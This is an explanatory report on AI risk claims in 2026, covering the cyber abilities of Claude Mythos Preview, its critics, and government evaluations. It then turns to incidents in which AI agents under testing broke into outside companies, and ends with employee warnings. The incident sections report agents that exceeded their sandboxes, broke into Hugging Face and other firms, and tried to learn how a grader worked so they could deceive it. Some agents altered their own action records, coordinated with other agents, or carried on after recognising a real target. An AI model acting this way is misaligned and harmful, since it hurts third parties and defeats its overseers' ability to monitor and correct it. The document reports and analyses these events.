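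Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### A marketing stunt, or a shortage of computing power

Technology columnist Parmy Olson, cybersecurity journalist Kim Zetter and some security specialists raised the publicity objection. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and televisions worldwide. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier described the project as "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically.

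Both men accept that AI finds real flaws, and Stenberg thinks that projects which do not use it are leaving their flaws for attackers to find. They complain that Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as exceptional when other models could do much the same. This complaint is more useful than a general suspicion that Anthropic wanted publicity, because other people can check it by comparing the models.

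Other critics suspected that Anthropic restricted access because the model was too expensive to run for everyone. The company charged $25 for every million tokens (words or parts of words) that a customer sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. According to Carlini and colleagues, a thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total, or less than $20 each on average. That is a lot for a single request, and a general release might well have strained Anthropic's supply of computing power. But the company could have dealt with a shortage by charging more or limiting how much each customer used. It also gave access to some of the world's largest technology companies and encouraged them to scan enormous amounts of code, which would be a strange choice if it were trying to save computing power. Both explanations could still be true, since a company that worries about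 attackers may also be glad to postpone an expensive launch.

Anthropic's hashes and its promise to report within 90 days made its warning more credible, because critics could hold the company to them. It published its first report after 45 days. The $100 million in credits is less persuasive, because credits cost a company less than their face value and these introduced the model to customers who could afford to keep using it.

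### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Stenberg had signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview, but weeks later he still did not have it. Someone else then ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results on 6 May. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, hardly any of which were false alarms.

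Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than those tools had, and concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the earlier tools had removed the easier bugs and that the model might do better on other software.

A later release of curl made the model's result look less impressive. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, all of low or medium severity, which people had found in a community effort after the Mythos scan. One was 25 years old, so it must have been in the code Mythos Preview examined. The model might have found it in a longer search, since Stenberg's report came from what he called a first scan, while Anthropic's team made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD.

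Linux developers had noticed the general improvement before Anthropic announced anything. In March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong, until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, adds that Kroah-Hartman had also asked an AI tool for problems and fixes. It returned 60, and about two-thirds of the fixes were right. The others were wrong but still pointed to a fairly real problem.

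Kroah-Hartman did not know whether the tools had improved or more people had started using them. He described the new kernel reports as "tiny things", though there have been many. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes a chart he shared, in which the number of vulnerabilities found per release rises from around 500 to nearly 2,000.

Some critics also claimed that smaller models, which anyone can download, could find some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. This is weaker evidence if researchers gave the model the faulty section of code, because finding a flaw there is far easier than searching an entire operating system. In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic accepted part of the argument. It wrote that many generally available models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but that they missed the most sophisticated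 ones and could not exploit flaws as effectively as Mythos Preview.

The best evidence that the new model was also better at finding flaws comes from Mozilla. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The increase is more impressive because the easier flaws should have been scarcer by the second search, but the totals do not measure how much effort went into each search. Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said that the model could find every kind of vulnerability that humans could, but that Mozilla had not seen it find any that an elite human researcher would have missed. His comments are consistent with Anthropic's original claim that the model surpassed "all but the most skilled humans".

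Schneier went too far in writing that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models, because Mozilla's experience suggests that it sometimes did. Stenberg's narrower conclusion about curl holds up well. Neither man tested the ability that worried Anthropic most, which was building exploits and combining them into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that this ability was a primary reason for restricting the model. A smaller model that finds the same flaws would weaken the case for the restriction only if it could also exploit them.

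### What the British government's testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April. AISI researchers first gave the model isolated exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

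A real attack requires many steps in the right order, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment.

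AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. At Anthropic's prices, before any discount, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model wrote. An organised criminal group could afford this, but a teenager probably could not.

The imitation network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff trying to stop the intruder, it lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but that its ability to defeat good defences was uncertain. The result supports Anthropic's claim that the model could carry out attacks with little human help, but falls well short of showing that it could break into a well-protected bank.

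In May AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed the Cooling Tower exercise before.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend. AISI measures the trend separately, by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or nearly tripled in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, equivalent to almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" both trends, but that it was unclear whether a new, faster one had begun.

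This counts against Marcus on the measure that matters most for hacking, although a model could still be close to trend on general ability. The comparison also depends on whether one counts steps or completed attacks. An increase from 16 steps to 22 looks like ordinary progress, but a network's owner cares whether the attacker finishes, and Opus 4.6 never did. Even a model exactly on trend could be the first to pass a dangerous threshold. GPT-5.5's result supports a different sceptical point, that Anthropic's lead was short. Anthropic had predicted this and given it as the reason for hurrying.

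### How many of the reports were right?

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had announced thousands of vulnerabilities without giving false-positive rates, the share of reports that turn out to be wrong. A scanner that flags everything will find every flaw, but it will overwhelm the people who check its reports. Anthropic had said in April that professional reviewers usually agreed with the model about how severe a flaw was, but this agreement did not show how many of the remaining reports described no flaw at all.

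The table gives fuller figures that were published later. They come from Anthropic, two assessments by the curl team, and an analysis by the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The last row is from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and concerns a scanning service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. Stenberg does not know which model the service uses.

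| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's contractors, April | 198 vulnerability reports | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases |
| Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic, May | 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical | 90.6% were real; 62.4% were high or critical |
| curl team, May | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false positives |
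| Maintainers, about five months after the launch | Published findings with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers | Maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical; Claude rated 91.5% high or critical |
| curl team, November | 45 reported vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 4 that were neither |

The false-positive rate in May was therefore 9.4%, which is low for an automated search. The November results from curl help explain why maintainers may still feel they are getting exaggerated reports. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, almost exactly the share that the security firms had found in May. But the curl team considered only 11% of the 45 to be vulnerabilities. A maintainer can therefore truthfully say that most of the reports are not security problems, even though Anthropic can also truthfully say that most are real. However, the scanner had rated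 44 of the 45 as low in severity, and the curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

The severity ratings are less reliable. The more other people reviewed Anthropic's findings, the less often they agreed that the flaws were as severe as the model had rated them, though these samples differ too much to show a decline over time. In the ledger that Garrity examined, maintainers classed only about half of the findings as high or critical. The claim of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" is still plausible, because even the confirmed rate from May implies nearly 3,900 in open-source software if it holds for the unchecked findings, though the number that maintainers would accept may be lower.

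Garrity also questions Anthropic's later claim that 91.4% of its findings are true positives, because its public ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because another 2,096 findings were waiting with maintainers, who can usually reject a report faster than they can write, test and release a patch. His complaint about the bookkeeping is stronger, because Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings when the ledger listed 202, and the company had updated the ledger only in two large batches. VulnCheck profits from selling information that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities matter, but anyone can check these totals.

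### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic said that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The partners are well placed to judge their own software, but most of these figures reached the public through Anthropic, and outsiders could not examine the flaws behind them. Schneier's objection to being told "trust us" is therefore fair when applied to the total of ten thousand.

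Patches came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severity levels, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the total at 97 patched out of 1,596. Most of the reports were only weeks old, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

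In late May Stenberg described the effect on curl's small team. Security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and they were much better than before. For each one, he had to check the claim, judge its importance, write a patch and explain the problem publicly. He already worked about 50 hours a week, and his wife had begun to worry about his health. He called the influx "high quality chaos". Few of these reports came from Anthropic, and none revealed a high-severity vulnerability. The last one found in curl dated from October 2023.

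Companies repairing their own software did better. Customers of Claude Security, a product built on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. A head start helps only defenders who have time to write patches, and $4 million in donations pays for few programmers. Project Glasswing therefore helped large firms with paid security staff more than the volunteers whose code those firms depend on.

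Anthropic admitted that the model was adding to the load on "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". That does not make the restriction a mistake, because if the company had released the model to everyone in April, maintainers would have had the same backlog and attackers could have used the model to search for the unpatched flaws.

### From a restricted model to restricted functions

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later that month it released Claude Fable 5, a model with safeguards against misuse, to the public. It had always said it hoped to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview widely once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. But on 22 May it had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

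Outsiders cannot tell from the dates whether Anthropic was close to finishing its safeguards in May or lowered its standard once competitors were catching up. To judge, they would need to know how often a determined attacker can get past Fable 5's safeguards, and how much that attacker could then do.

In September OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in a similar way. It classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's decision gives Anthropic's warning some support, because a competitor that thought the warning was empty could have gained customers by offering what Anthropic withheld. It does not rule out publicity as a motive, since OpenAI had a reason to copy Anthropic if calling a model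 dangerous is good advertising. OpenAI also had a more pressing reason to be careful, because its agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

By 6 October Anthropic was selling different levels of access. Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers, each with fewer blocks on cyber work than ordinary customers face, and Anthropic decides who qualifies. Members of Project Glasswing move into a tier called Specialized Access. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1, so the decision for each customer is now which functions to unlock.

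These restrictions make it hard to test Anthropic's most serious prediction, that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" if such abilities spread to people who would not use them responsibly. If no wave of attacks follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic thought. AISI and Mozilla confirmed much of what the company said about the model's abilities, but neither could measure how much harm a general release in April would have caused.

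### Evidence and secrecy since GPT-2

Anthropic offered much better evidence in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had offered hand-picked samples and a list of imagined abuses. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with an earlier model on the same tasks, described patched flaws in enough detail for specialists to check, and committed itself to documents it would release later. A government institute published its own tests within weeks. People could still argue over what the measurements showed about how severe the flaws were or how far ahead the model was.

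Anthropic also withheld more than OpenAI had in 2019. Critics of GPT-2 could experiment with its smallest version from the first day, but Anthropic released no smaller version of Mythos Preview and kept the details of nearly all the flaws secret until developers could patch them. It had a good reason for that secrecy, which OpenAI had lacked, since attackers can immediately use a description of an unpatched flaw. But it meant that even Stenberg, who maintains some of the world's most widely used software and had signed the contract, had to judge the model from a report someone else had produced.

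## AI agents break into outside systems, summer 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works on a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action, sometimes for days, without a person approving each step. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later acknowledged that their models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

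A warning, such as the letter AI company employees published that July, concerns possible future harm, so readers have to judge it largely by their opinion of the speaker. An incident leaves records that investigators can examine, and involves a victim who can speak without the developer's permission. Anthropic chose when to announce Claude Mythos Preview, but OpenAI could not choose when Hugging Face would report a break-in. Even so, the developer holds most of the records, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what those facts imply for later models.

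### The victim reports first

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of AI agents had entered part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal data and credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It did not know whose model the agents ran on, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

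Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the material. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. OpenAI says in its 26 August technical report that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems prompted an investigation, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI identified itself publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

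The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to exchange messages, gained access to the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face.

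### What the agents were trying to do

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

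The agents had soon worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed an automated grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for using a forbidden method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the answers they had.

OpenAI's report gives a different motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. The disagreement matters because stealing answers is a familiar kind of cheating, whereas studying a grader to deceive it is closer to what people who warn about loss of control fear. Human supervisors also rely on records of what a model did. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering their records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them as experiments. In the cases METR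 saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated grader and never about deceiving people.

METR had too much material to read by hand, so it delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators did not catch these agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They also could not question the research model responsible for most of the attack.

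METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR said that it had noted in the report any removal important to the conclusions. The investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

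OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out two of the most important questions: how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR had listed both among the questions a full investigation should cover, and had said such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies in an environment provided by Irregular, a testing firm. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and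 Irregular.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing malicious code on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the code, which ran on 15 outside systems.
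- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though it had already broken in.

The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth case, from January, that it had found only in August. It had searched about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

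Meta's case reached the public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published in The Information, Mann cited unnamed sources who said that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and made changes there. Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular, and Google confirmed this months later.

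| Developer | When the break-ins happened | Who first told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | The victim, Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, in September |
| Meta | Date not public | The Information, in early August |
| Google | May | Apparently the press, with confirmation from Google |

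### Had OpenAI lost control?

People who had long warned about loss of control saw the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot. The agents acted against their operators' intentions. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. They were only trying to pass a test, but in the process they collected credentials, computing resources and allies. This fits the argument, set out by Swoboda and colleagues, that gathering resources is useful for almost any goal.

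It is harder to judge whether OpenAI could reliably stop or correct the agents. On 6 July, after finding that agents had taken over an internal software service, OpenAI replaced the service and blocked the routes they had used. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, on 20 July, it stopped the tests, and within days it had shut down the research model. Its staff had failed to correct the agents' behaviour but could still switch them off. This was a serious failure of control, but much less severe than the permanent loss of control described in the gravest warnings.

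OpenAI calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Other findings in the same report make the behaviour look less exceptional. In May, during training unrelated to hacking, an agent that needed an unavailable protein database left a note asking other agents for the file. Others soon began leaving notes too. Agents could meet similar obstacles in ordinary office work, where missing files and broken tools are common. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that agents probed forbidden systems more often as one training run went on.

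The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted on 1 October, was worried about agents outside the laboratory. He argued that replacing the test agents with personal assistants, and the shared software service with email and office chat, would create the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another. OpenAI could point to the extra protections in its products. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in those products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That result is reassuring about the products if outside testers can reproduce it, but the July attack came from models running without the same protections.

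### Bad security or bad behaviour?

Much of what happened looks like an ordinary security failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons, to isolate anything that runs code and to watch the credentials that machines use, "are older than the headline". The centre, which monitors attacks on the internet, thought the attacker's speed and independence were new, but not its methods.

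Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the more serious discovery of 5 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests within two days. It now accepts that some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

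The explanation fits the other developers' cases even better. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet. One testing firm was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, which also points to a shared weakness in how companies ran these tests.

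A configuration error explains how a model reached a real company, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising where it was. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make a model act as its developers intend), arguing that the models had followed their instructions while mistaken about their surroundings. The website noze, in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, interprets the September assessment as contradicting that explanation, while The Next Web continues to emphasise the misconfiguration. Both accounts can be right, because noze is discussing the models' conduct and The Next Web is discussing how they got online.

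The explanations about security and control can therefore both be true. Better barriers would probably have prevented all these break-ins, but a developer that relies on barriers must keep improving them as its models get better at finding gaps.

### An unintended advertisement

When a company's software breaks into a well-defended business, the break-in also shows what the software can do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's first statement attributed the attack partly to a model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The statement called the model pre-release, which could have sounded like news of a coming product. By August OpenAI was calling it a research prototype it had never intended to release. When Google's case came out, Willison joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as though breaking into companies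 were a benchmark.

The publicity objection doesn't explain well why the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in, since Hugging Face disclosed it first and had gone to law enforcement. The objection is stronger against Anthropic, which chose when to announce its incidents and ended the announcement with four contrasts with OpenAI's, most of which favoured Anthropic. But Anthropic also reported that a model on sale had knowingly continued an attack, even though the victims it had contacted had noticed nothing. If Anthropic wanted publicity, it probably wanted to be known for candour more than for having powerful models.

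The investigations also found mixed evidence of the models' abilities. METR thought the agents had together done things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the grader, and they spent days trying to evade a check that did not exist. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

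Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Their statements are evidence against deliberate harm, but they are less reassuring about control, because the agents took private data even without intending any.

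### Did the sceptics change their minds?

David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025, and he was still dismissing calls for a slowdown in the autumn of 2026, after the intrusions and after OpenAI had paused some of its training. He objected mainly to the companies' motives, and the intrusions provided little evidence about them.

The clearest change was OpenAI's move from resisting California's rules in 2025 to calling for binding national rules in September 2026, though the company had not doubted the danger itself before then.

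Mhairi Aitken said in response to the intrusions that the agents were in tests designed to measure hacking. This is true of the break-ins at Hugging Face and the other companies, but not of the agents in May that improvised a message board because they needed a missing file.

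## Warnings from employees, 2023 to 2026

The public learned of the summer's break-ins from a victim, the companies and the press. Much else that happens inside an AI company becomes public only if an employee talks about it. Employees may be more believable than their employers, because they can describe what they saw without a press office editing it, and because some of them lose money or a career by speaking. They aren't necessarily better forecasters, though, since an engineer who knows exactly how well this month's model performs may know no more than an outsider about what a model will do in 2035.

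### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's language models, left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

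Hinton was not a whistleblower in the usual sense, since he accused his employer of nothing and disclosed no secrets. He left a senior post at 75, when he had little of his career ahead of him. One of his main arguments was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share what they learned, which human brains cannot do. Anyone can examine that argument without seeing Google's models, and his resignation does not make it stronger, though it is some evidence that he meant it.

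### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, shares they had already earned that were probably worth millions of dollars. Business Insider reported that a Californian employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

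Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the clause existed but said he was embarrassed by it and had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published papers from April 2023 with his signature on them. They set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it wide powers over former employees' shares. He may not have read the clause, but his signature made his explanation harder to accept. OpenAI says it has since reversed the policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*.

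Because of the agreements, silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they had no worries. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Quartz reported that he lost his equity as a result, which conflicts with Altman's assurance that the company never took any back. Whether or not he lost it, he expected to when he refused, and that matters more for judging his sincerity.

### A right to warn

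On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, according to TIME. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" named risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. Its complaint was that confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law. The first of the letter's four principles asked companies not to forbid criticism about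 risk or punish it by withholding money an employee had already earned.

The signatories offered no new evidence that AI was dangerous, but outsiders could check their claim about the contracts, and the leaked documents supported it. On this point the staff were more reliable than the company's chief executive. That gives outsiders a reason to take employees seriously when they describe how their companies behave, though it does not show that employees are right about the risk of extinction.

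### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026 many more employees were speaking out, with their employers' approval. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, had 1,134 signatories that day, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The number later passed 1,300.

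The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

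Most signatories risked little by signing. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The letter is therefore little help in judging whether staff are more credible than their company, because staff and management at two of the companies were saying the same thing. Some signatories still felt exposed, since 267 of the 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

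Several reported what only an insider could observe. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud said that a year earlier he had written his own code, but that he now wrote none and gave Claude high-level instructions instead. These are first-hand reports of a step towards recursive self-improvement. But neither man gave figures, and people can be poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

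The comments also show that a signature reveals little about the signer's views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Many people who signed the 2023 pause letter had similar reservations.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too mild. Its first sentence says that a dramatically better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi, who reprints this criticism in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agrees with much of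 it but argues that many of the signatories would not have signed a blunter letter. That is probably true, so the letter cannot show how worried its signatories were, and at least one of them was much more worried than its wording suggests.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, signed the statement in July and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. In seven posts on X he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that "the people building AI" sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before the decade ended. By 13 September the posts had 169 million views, according to the personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

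Coxon said many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. Anthropic, he said, understood the danger but felt compelled to race in case somebody less careful won. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not decide on in its internal chats. He was still optimistic about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely. Preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, according to the extracts in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

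Coxon resigned from Anthropic when it was about to sell shares to the public. The TechCrunch editor Anthony Ha thought this set him apart from executives who warn of danger and stay in their posts. Coxon insisted that the fear was not a "marketing stunt". His resignation makes that easier to believe, as does his accusation that the company was gambling with people's lives.

He published no documents or test results. Pretraining researchers see how quickly new models improve, so he was well placed to say that progress was not slowing. That experience helped him less in predicting systems that could "hack anything" or transform a field overnight, since nobody has worked with one. Prospect therefore had reason to complain that journalists hardly asked what his claims were based on.

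Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers privately express more fear than they admit to the press. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Amodei said within days that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. These responses support the claim that people at Anthropic are afraid, but they don't show that the fear is justified. The phrase "the people building AI" is also too broad, since Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta who had signed the same statement as Coxon, had written in July that he thought good outcomes were most likely.

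Senator Bernie Sanders said he agreed with Coxon's concerns and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

### More than one chance in ten

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), was one of the colleagues who answered Coxon. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* also quotes his view that the risk from present models is low. He was worried about a superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement.

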